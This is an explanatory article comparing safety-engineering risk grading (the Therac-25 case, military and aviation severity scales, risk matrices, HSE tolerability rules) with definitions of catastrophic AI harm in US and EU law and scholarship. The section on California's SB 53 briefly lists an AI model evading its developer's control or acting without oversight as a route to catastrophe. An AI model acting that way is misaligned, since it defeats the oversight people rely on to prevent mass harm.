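# Minor and catastrophic failures in AI systems: how safety engineering and AI safety tell them apart and try to prevent the worst

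## What does safety mean for a computer system?

Safety engineering is the branch of engineering that tries to keep machines from injuring people, destroying property or damaging the environment. It developed around machines such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, and expanded to include software once computers began to control them. AI safety is a younger field that studies how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it. Both start from the fact that every complex system fails sometimes. Most failures do little harm, such as when a navigation app picks a slow road or a chatbot gets a date wrong, but a few kill people. Much of the work in both fields is therefore deciding which failures people can tolerate and which must almost never happen, then finding ways to keep the worst ones rare.

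### The basic terms

*Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, uses the example of a delivery robot that drives along the pavement. A *failure* is any event in which a system does not do what its makers meant it to do, whether or not anyone is harmed, such as the robot's camera software missing a pedestrian. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some of the conditions it may meet. For example, a robot that drives too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians may hit somebody on a crowded street, but will do no harm on an empty one. *Severity* is how bad the harm is if it happens (a bruise, a broken hip, a death), regardless of how likely it is. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers often multiply the two, or sort each into rough classes, and deal with the largest risks first. A risk can be large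 because the harm would be severe, as with a reactor meltdown, which is very rare, or because the harm is likely, as with car crashes, most of which do only moderate harm.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, give the dominant definition of safety in industry: a system is safe when it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. A safe system can therefore still carry some risk. A *tolerable risk* is one that those entitled to decide accept in return for some benefit, provided that someone keeps it under control. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a US expert committee, likewise treats a system as safe once engineers have reduced its risk below the level that society tolerates in that setting.

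Safety in this sense is never absolute. In 2022, the fatality risk for commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. People call that safe even though the risk is not zero. Engineers can estimate how likely a harm is and rate its severity, but deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement.

### A reliable system can be unsafe

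Reliability is the degree to which a system or component performs as specified, and engineers often measure it as the average time between failures. It differs from safety, though the two are easy to confuse because a machine that makes fewer mistakes ought to cause fewer accidents. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, traces the confusion to older electro-mechanical machines, which engineers could test almost exhaustively, removing the design errors before anyone used them. The remaining failures came from parts wearing out, so reliability was a fair stand-in for safety. Software does not wear out, and nobody can test a large program in every condition it may meet. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she adds that accidents increasingly happen without any component failing, when components that each meet their requirements do something dangerous together. She attributes nearly all accidents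 involving software to flawed requirements, where the program did what its specification asked but the specification was wrong or had a gap.

Her standard example, which *Safety* retells, is a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often. But when a thick-walled tank does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises would do more for safety, even on a tank with thinner walls.

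### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

The Therac-20, a radiotherapy machine, was unreliable but safe. Its successor, the Therac-25, is one of the best-known cases of software killing people. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history of both machines from lawsuits, company letters and the files of US and Canadian regulators. Both were linear accelerators, which treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and the French company CGR built the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an older accelerator that could run without one. They kept the older machine's protective circuits and its interlocks, which physically stop the beam from starting when something is out of place.

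Students at the University of Chicago trained on a Therac-20, and its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class arrived, sometimes three times a week. Frank Borger, the physicist there, found that editing the treatment settings in certain ways triggered a software error. The error was just a nuisance, as Leveson and Turner put it, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so no patient was in danger.

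The Therac-25 had the same error in its software, and far less hardware to catch it. AECL designed this model around the computer from the outset and chose not to duplicate all the old interlocks. Software both positioned the turntable that carried the equipment for each kind of treatment and checked that it was in position. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times that of electron treatment, because a filter between the beam and the patient absorbs so much of it. If the filter is not in place, the patient receives an enormous dose. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number.

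Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. The first, in Marietta, Georgia, probably received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. When the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could have delivered an unspread beam, AECL's engineers told him it could not. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped and the display read "no dose". The operator followed standard practice and pressed the key to proceed, then did so again each time the machine stopped. Operators had stopped worrying about these halts because they were so frequent and had so little consequence. A therapist at another clinic reported around 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

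AECL suspected a faulty switch in Hamilton but could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch mechanism and claimed that this improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange striped burns that December, the staff ruled out the machine as the cause, and their physicist later gave AECL's figure as one reason.

Staff at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, found the cause in the spring of 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-ray, saw that the prescription called for electrons, and quickly moved the cursor up to correct the letter, as she had done many times. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202. She pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations suggest that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot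 about a centimetre across. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same correction for another man, who died on 1 May. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce Malfunction 54 at will by making the edit quickly.

Leveson and Turner explain how the code caused the failure. One part of the program read the chosen mode, loaded the beam settings for it and then spent about eight seconds setting the magnets. Another part, running at the same time, moved the turntable. If the operator corrected the mode within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to match but the beam settings stayed the same, and no check compared the two. The turntable was then in position for electrons while the beam ran at X-ray strength. The chambers that measured the dose could not handle such an intense beam and gave a low reading,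 which is why the operator saw an underdose reported.

While AECL was still working on its corrections, a different software defect caused another overdose at Yakima in January 1987. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine use of the machine, and insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. Edward Miller, an FDA official, later wrote that nobody could be certain of having found every software error, but that he was confident the new safety features would prevent the worst consequences of the next one. Leveson and Turner similarly conclude that there will always be another software bug, so no single bug should be able to cause a disaster.

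Comparing the two machines is about as close to an experiment as the history of accidents offers, but it isn't a clean one, because their programs shared routines and were not identical. The record is also incomplete. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official investigation took place, and the software explanation for Hamilton is an inference from its similarity to Yakima. Besides the missing interlocks, Leveson and Turner blame the reliance on a single programmer, who left little documentation, and AECL's lack of a proper system for following up accident reports. They also say that coding errors are an unusual cause of computer-related accidents. Still, the same routines were harmless in one machine and lethal in the other, and the conclusion Leveson and Turner draw applies to other systems too: safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself.

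*Safety* applies this to machine learning. A model trained on data has no proper specification, so it is often unclear what counts as correct behaviour, and further training will not remove all its mistakes. The chapter recommends treating every such model as an unreliable component and asking what happens in the rest of the system when it is wrong.

### How computer safety became a field

Rigorous methods for safety engineering mostly date from the years after the Second World War, when the US Atomic Energy Commission was arguing in public about nuclear power. NASA's ASK Magazine, in *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), describes system safety as covering the whole machine and many kinds of loss, including the loss of a mission. In 1979, a committee of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems founded the SAFECOMP conferences on computer safety. IFAC, the international federation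 for automatic control, listed the first one, held in Stuttgart that May, as a workshop on the safety of computer control systems. Leveson's survey *Software Safety* followed in 1986, the year of the Tyler deaths, and her book *Safeware* in 1995. The 44th SAFECOMP conference, in Stockholm in September 2025, brought together around 200 people from over 20 countries, according to its host, the Swedish university KTH (2025).

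### Why the word is disputed in AI

People who work on AI use "safety" much more broadly than this tradition did. Fearnley and Habli describe the change as "concept creep", a term that the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the way words about harm widen in meaning over time. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word now also covers new kinds of conduct, such as online abuse and the shunning of adults at work, and milder acts that are neither repeated nor intended. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has widened in both ways.

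The meaning of safety has also widened to include systemic injustice, which is harm that works through institutions and falls on whole groups. The British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) counted biased outputs and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called for an "expansive" definition of safety and listed harms ranging from car crashes to poor working conditions in the AI supply chain.

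The other sideways extension is existential risk, the possibility that future AI systems escape human control and cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. One could object that the engineering definition already covered extinction, since it is the gravest possible harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. This answers the objection for those harms but not for extinction, which is new more because the threat is speculative than because the harm is of a different kind.

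"Safety" now also covers less severe harms, such as effects on mood and emotional wellbeing. The older definition included psychological harm only if it was severe, such as trauma. Fearnley and Habli point to Zeng and colleagues (2024), who want safety tests for AI systems to cover offensive language and hate speech, and to Zhang and colleagues (2024), who propose a mental health benchmark. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change largely to the technology. A chatbot, unlike a pressure vessel or railway signal, can adapt to one person's weaknesses in conversation, and an effect that is mild for most users may be serious for a vulnerable one.

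Their evidence is a set of selected quotations, and they do not measure how usage has shifted over the years. They acknowledge that they compare engineering with AI as much as the past with the present. Their baseline is also only one strand of the older tradition, since system safety, as NASA's ASK Magazine describes it, already counted a lost mission as a loss. Still, the drift is easy to find. *Safety* lists stress, poverty and political polarisation among the harms an accident can cause, though it otherwise follows classic safety engineering closely.

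Fearnley and Habli see benefits in the expansion, though they do not say whether it is good or bad on balance. A wider concept pushes developers to look beyond the technical parts of a system to the people and institutions around it, and to how one risk contributes to another. It could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When "safety" could mean many things, whoever writes the argument has to say which harms it covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

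Some of the problems they describe are practical. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point by imagining that the US agency that protects workers from physical injury also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who had lost their jobs. A field responsible for so much may do none of it well. The expansion has also caused conflict, since some researchers who work on reliability or fairness want nothing to do with the movements that promote concern about existential risk. A vague word is also easier to abuse. Fearnley and Habli adopt the term "safetywashing" for passing off a general gain in a model's abilities as a gain in safety.

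Much of this dispute is about which harms count as safety problems. How bad a harm must be to count as a catastrophe is a separate question. A chatbot that leaves its users slightly lonelier is a safety problem under the wide definition but not a catastrophe under any definition. Most people might call the collapse of a country's democratic institutions a catastrophe, yet it would fall outside the engineering definition of safety if it did not harm anyone's health, property or the environment. So a person can want "safety" to cover everyday harms without lowering the threshold for catastrophe. A law that reserves "catastrophic" for mass death or vast financial loss also leaves open whether smaller harms are safety problems.

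## How do engineers grade failures and decide which are tolerable?

Engineers usually grade a failure on how bad its effects would be and how often they expect it to happen. They then check both grades against a rule for what they may accept. Several industries have written such rules into standards. These standards use many of the same terms but define them differently, so a failure that counts as catastrophic in one can be a class lower in another.

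### Two severity scales

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, covers military equipment, including its software, from design to disposal. It has four severity categories, and a failure belongs in a category if it could meet any of that category's conditions.

| Category | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
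| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible but significant | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

On this scale, the crash of a $12 million drone in an empty desert is a catastrophe, in the same category as a soldier's death. An accident that kills a thousand people is also in that category, because the top category has no upper limit. The dollar thresholds are a policy choice, and the 2012 edition raised them.

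The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American civil aircraft, grades failures by their effect on a flight. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also called Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, describes one accepted way for makers of large aeroplanes to show that their systems meet the safety rules. The circular sorts failures into five classes and sets how often each class may occur.

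| Class | Effect on the aeroplane and crew | Effect on passengers and others | Highest permitted frequency, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
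| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aeroplane | Two or more deaths | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA would therefore class a failure that kills one passenger as hazardous, while the Department of Defense would class it as catastrophic. The FAA does not consider financial loss when it classifies failures. Its rule had no "hazardous" class until August 2024, though the European counterpart did.

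### The worse the effect, the rarer it must be

In the FAA's table, each step up in severity makes the permitted frequency a hundred times lower. The FAA calls a failure "probable" if engineers expect it at least once in the life of every aeroplane of a given type. It calls a failure "extremely improbable" if they do not expect it to ever occur on any aeroplane of that type, and only failures in this category are allowed to be catastrophic.

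A fleet of 5,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years will log 375 million hours. If a catastrophic failure is exactly at the limit of one in a billion per hour, the fleet will more likely than not retire without it happening. But the limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. If a design had a hundred of them, all exactly at the limit, the same fleet would have about 37 catastrophic accidents on average.

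The hundred comes from a safety standard that British regulators drew up for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these. They concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking every possible fault against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the total equally among them. That gave each kind a limit of one per billion flight hours.

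The famous one-in-a-billion figure thus came from a rough accident rate, a rough share and a convenient round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, but it tells manufacturers not to rely on the number alone. A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

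### From severity to rigour

Frequencies work well for parts that wear out, since engineers can count how often a pump or a relay breaks. Software often has no such history, so instead of relying on a probability, the Department of Defense combines the severity of the worst result with how much control the software has. Software that controls dangerous equipment by itself, leaving people no time to step in, gets the strictest of five levels if its failure could be catastrophic. The developers must then analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Software that only gives a human operator information gets a less strict level for the same severity. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people in US defence procurement, adds that the same process must cover hazards from AI and autonomous weapons.

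Similarly, the FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex, integrated system exhaustively, and asks for more rigorous development when a malfunction would have worse effects.

Other industries have turned this idea into formal grades. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial electronic safety systems, covers equipment that is meant to prevent an accident or limit its damage. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *Control systems* that this equipment, together with other measures, should reduce the overall risk to a tolerable level. IEC 61508 has four "safety integrity levels", and engineers choose one by working out how much risk the equipment has to remove.

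Suppose a chemical tank would burst about once every 20 years without a relief system, and its owners can tolerate a burst once in 10,000 years. The relief system must make bursts 500 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. That puts it in level 2, which covers failure rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000. If the tank stood beside a school, the owners might tolerate a burst only once in 100,000 years. The relief system could then fail at most once in 5,000 times, which puts it in level 3, where the standard requires stricter methods for designing and checking both hardware and software.

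ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, rates a failure by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings give the failure a level from A to D, or no level. If the steering could lock at motorway speed, the injuries might be fatal, the situation is common and few drivers could do anything about it, so the steering gets level D. An equally deadly failure gets only level B if nearly all drivers could control it, and level A if few could but the situation almost never arises. The rating for driver control means little in a car without a driver.

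A high level under either standard shows that the developers took more care, but for software it does not measure how often the program will fail.

### Working through a risk matrix

Many organisations combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a table with severity along one side, likelihood along the other and a risk level in each cell. This is the matrix in MIL-STD-882E, with the example probabilities from its appendix. The standard adds a sixth row, "eliminated", for hazards that can no longer occur.

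| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

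The Therac-25 is a useful example, although it was a medical machine and came decades before this edition of the standard. A massive overdose from the machine can kill, so the severity of that failure is catastrophic. Eleven machines gave six such overdoses in under two years. That record fits either "occasional", which means likely to happen at some time in the life of one machine, or "probable", which means likely to happen several times. A catastrophic failure is a High risk at either level.

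AECL, the manufacturer, would have placed the failure in a different cell. In 1983 it estimated the probability of the wrong beam energy at 10⁻¹¹, which is far into the "improbable" row, and the matrix rates a catastrophic but improbable failure as a Medium risk. The matrix cannot correct a bad estimate, and anyone who sees only the word "Medium" cannot tell how weak the estimate behind it is.

On the older Therac-20, the same software error only tripped fuses and breakers. That failure was frequent but did negligible harm, so it counts as a Medium risk, the same as a lethal overdose that the manufacturer believed would almost never happen.

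### The case against risk matrices

Ties like this are common. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical table of this kind can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than a tenth. Most pairs get the same rating or an unclear one because each cell covers a wide range. The "remote" row above runs from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the catastrophic column covers any number of deaths from one up.

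A matrix can also rank two hazards in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example of this, which concerns fuel leaks under an earlier edition of the military standard. The current edition has the same problem. For example, a two-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million and a nine-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $9 million both count as remote. The first is rated Serious because the loss is catastrophic, and the second is rated Medium because the loss is critical. But the lower-rated hazard has an average loss of $8,100, about 400 times the other's $20.

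Cox showed that a risk matrix can rank hazards less accurately than a coin toss. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through the proof, explains that this can happen when likelihood falls as impact rises. Suppose a matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and rates a hazard high if both scores are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that the two scores of every hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.15 is rated medium, and multiplying the scores gives a risk of 0.09. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. No medium hazard in this example has a larger risk than any low one, so whenever two hazards get different ratings, the matrix ranks the less risky one higher, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

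This matters for safety because machines often have many small failures and few large ones. But real hazards don't lie on such a neat line, so the example shows only that a matrix can fail this badly, not that it usually does.

People also introduce errors when they use risk matrices. The Journal of Petroleum Technology (JPT) reported on a review of 30 oil-industry papers that demonstrate matrices and promote them as best practice. JPT's *Risk management* lists "centering bias," the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, among the known flaws. This bias crowds hazards into the middle of the table and makes the ties worse.

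Defenders of matrices usually point to their practical benefits. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that matrices produce quick results in a workshop and present complicated data clearly, though he concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a later reply to Cox, Talbot objects that the paper's one table of consequences is a poor example and that it lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. Better descriptions would help people agree on a rating but would not fix the ranking errors. The military standard defines its categories in dollars and gives example probabilities, yet its matrix still ranks the risks in the example above in the wrong order.

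A stronger defence is that many organisations use the matrix to decide who has to approve a risk, and a rough sorting may be good enough for that. Cox notes in his abstract that little research has tested whether matrices improve decisions, so defenders have little evidence. But a mathematical proof also cannot show how well the same people would have decided without a matrix. It seems reasonable to use a matrix to sort a long list of hazards, then estimate likelihood and harm separately for any that could be severe.

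### Who decides what is tolerable

The Department of Defense defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without reducing it further, and it sets no numerical limit in that definition. Under the department's procurement rules, a programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks, but Serious risks need the approval of a more senior executive, and High risks need the approval of the top procurement official of the service concerned.

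Britain has published its reasoning in more detail. In the 1980s, Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, recommended that the government explain which risks it considered tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recalls that some experts thought risk figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp. The HSE published an account anyway because it believed the public ought to know the size of industrial risks and how they are controlled. In 2001, it extended the approach to all workplace hazards in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

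The document sorts risks into three regions. The regulator will not allow an unacceptable risk, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. For example, Britain banned the dye chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it is a potent carcinogen and exposure is very difficult to control. Broadly acceptable risks, at the other end, are those people treat as trivial in daily life. People accept the tolerable risks in between in return for something they want, such as jobs or electricity, but expect somebody to assess these risks properly, keep them as low as reasonably practicable and review them periodically.

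For the risk of death to one person, the HSE suggests these boundaries:

- Above 1 in 1,000 a year, a risk is unacceptable for almost any group of workers.
- Above 1 in 10,000 a year, a risk is unacceptable for members of the public who have it imposed on them for the good of society.
- Below 1 in a million a year, a risk is broadly acceptable for both.

The upper limits rarely make a difference because even some of the most dangerous industries fall below them. In 1999/2000, the death rate was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and 1 in 13,000 for workers in agriculture, forestry and related work. Public concern often matters more than the average risk. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, a risk low enough to count as broadly acceptable, but the HSE still took firm action because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety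 checks.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Most decisions about risk concern the tolerable region, where the duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) applies. The phrase takes its meaning from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

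In 2001, the HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and the HSE stresses that it is not the price of a life. Suppose that a new machine guard would reduce the annual risk of death for each of 200 workers by 1 in 10,000, and would last 20 years. It would prevent 0.4 deaths on average, which is worth £400,000, ignoring the adjustments that economists make for future costs and benefits. The employer clearly has to buy the guard if it costs £300,000, and probably also if it costs £600,000, because that is not grossly more than the benefit. The employer could refuse if it costs £40 million. The decision does not depend on whether the company can afford the guard.

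Employers rarely do this calculation. The HSE expects them to follow established good practice first, and assumes that the people who agreed on that practice struck the right balance. This approach is little help with a new technology, which may not have established good practice yet.

The HSE has never fixed a ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and the test is now being criticised. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), written by an independent taskforce, blames an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" for disproportionate decisions. It proposes that the government, rather than individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says the review would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. It also quotes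 an earlier court judgment that called the existing test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, the government is adopting all the recommendations and expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027. The HSE wrote in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles of its framework.

The argument is about how much to favour safety when estimates of costs and benefits are uncertain. Under the gross disproportion test, an employer who overestimates the cost of a guard or underestimates its benefit will often still have to buy it. A plain comparison of the two removes that margin for error, but it also frees money that might prevent more deaths elsewhere.

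### When one accident could kill many people

Limits on individual risk can miss large accidents. For example, a chemical plant might have 10,000 neighbours and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 100 of them. If all the neighbours are equally exposed, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this way in a given year. That is a tenth of the limit for the public, but few people would find it reassuring.

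The HSE therefore proposes a separate criterion for major industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The imaginary plant exceeds this limit by a factor of five. The figure comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, which is on the Thames and surrounded by oil and gas installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after some improvements. The HSE considers the criterion directly applicable only to major industrial installations. It may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, and nothing in its origin suggests that it would apply to software that millions of people use.

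To set limits for other numbers of deaths, engineers draw a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve. For each number N, it shows how often they expect an accident that kills N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and require the curve to stay below it. The slope of the line determines how much stricter the limit becomes as the number of deaths rises. With one common slope, the permitted frequency is ten times lower for ten times as many deaths. Starting from the HSE's figure, that would allow an accident with 500 or more deaths once in 50,000 years. Dutch guidance for chemical sites uses a steeper line, which makes the permitted frequency a hundred times lower for ten times as many deaths. With that slope, the limit for 500 or more deaths would be once in 500,000 years.

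Using the steeper line means treating one accident that kills 100 people as worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. This is reasonable, because a large accident can overwhelm hospitals, wipe out a whole community and destroy trust in an industry or government. The HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. Its guidance for sites with major accident hazards, *COMAH Safety Reports*, quotes the HSE solicitor's advice that judgements of gross disproportion should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

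The main argument against giving extra weight to large accidents is that a death is just as bad for the victim and the family whether or not others die on the same day. A regulator that gives this extra weight may spend money on preventing one death in an explosion when the same money could have prevented ten on building sites. The HSE's own valuation is consistent with this argument, since it puts the same £1 million on a death in large and small accidents alike. It may also be better to count the wider damage as a separate cost than to inflate the number of deaths to represent it.

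Limit lines also have a technical flaw, because they can rule out a site that would kill fewer people on average than one they allow. A site whose only possible accident would kill exactly 50 people once in 4,000 years breaks the gentler line through the HSE's figure, although it would kill an average of only 0.0125 people a year. A second site could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths and stay just within the limit at each size. Adding up the frequencies along its curve gives an average of about 0.075 deaths a year, six times as many as at the first site. The HSE acknowledges that the method has drawbacks but defends it as a helpful tool "in the absence of much else".

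The HSE is also cautious about enforcing the results. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not forcing sites to reduce a risk when the only problem is the number of people it could kill at once. Instead, operators should make inexpensive improvements voluntarily, and larger ones when old plant needs replacing.

The case for giving extra weight to large accidents seems strongest when the survivors could not recover. A country can rebuild after an explosion that kills 100 people, and its regulators can learn from it, but neither is possible after a disaster that destroys the country. FN-curves based on chemical plants cannot show how much extra weight such a disaster deserves, and the HSE lists the fear of irreversible harm to future generations among the concerns that have no agreed weights.

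## How bad must an AI harm be to count as catastrophic?

Most American laws and bills on advanced AI define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. European law sets a much lower threshold for some purposes and no numerical threshold for others. Scholars who study threats to civilisation set the threshold far higher.

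### The 50-person line in American law

California was the first state to enact it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will "materially contribute" to harm above the line (text in ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

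The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This list excludes many harms. Suppose hospitals use a frontier model to calculate drug doses, and a faulty update kills 60 patients in one night. These deaths would probably not count as a catastrophe under the law. Although the death toll is above the threshold, the model did not help to make a weapon, commit one of the listed crimes or escape anyone's control.

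The year before, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It defined "critical harm" as "mass casualties", without giving a number, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a number, which legislators lowered from more than 100 people to more than 50, according to two California Assembly analyses.

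New York's RAISE Act covers the same kind of models, and its threshold changed in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 defined critical harm as 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses California's term and sets the threshold at "more than fifty people". Enforcement will begin in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups a related Illinois measure, SB 315, with the California and New York laws because all three focus on making developers write and publish safety frameworks.

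The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, copies most of California's definition. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and does not count falls in the value of shares as property damage. A rogue model that caused a trillion-dollar stock market loss would therefore not meet the financial threshold by that loss alone.

### European and scholarly definitions

The European Union's AI Act does not define a catastrophe, but it defines two related terms. A "serious incident" is a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one or more deaths. Serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment also counts, as does a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A "systemic risk" comes from the most capable general-purpose models. It must be able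 to spread widely, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss.

Scholars started instead by asking what could threaten humanity. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković use the term loosely for risks of serious damage to human wellbeing on a global scale. They would count a disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, but not one that killed 10,000 or cost $10 billion, and they leave the range in between vague.

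In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction qualifies, and so does a permanent collapse of civilisation. Because Ord is concerned with permanent loss, a disaster that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors could eventually rebuild. A permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify even if it killed few people.

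| Definition | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU "serious incident" | "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | "serious harm to property or the environment" |
| "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than $1 billion |
| "Critical harm" in the 2025 RAISE text | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
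| "Critical harm" in SB 1047 (vetoed) | "mass casualties" | At least $500 million |
| EU "systemic risk" | Effects on health, safety, rights or society, with no number | "significant impact on the Union market" |
| Bostrom and Ćirković's global catastrophe | 10 million deaths qualify, 10,000 do not | $10 trillion qualifies, $10 billion does not |
| Ord's existential catastrophe | "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" | None |

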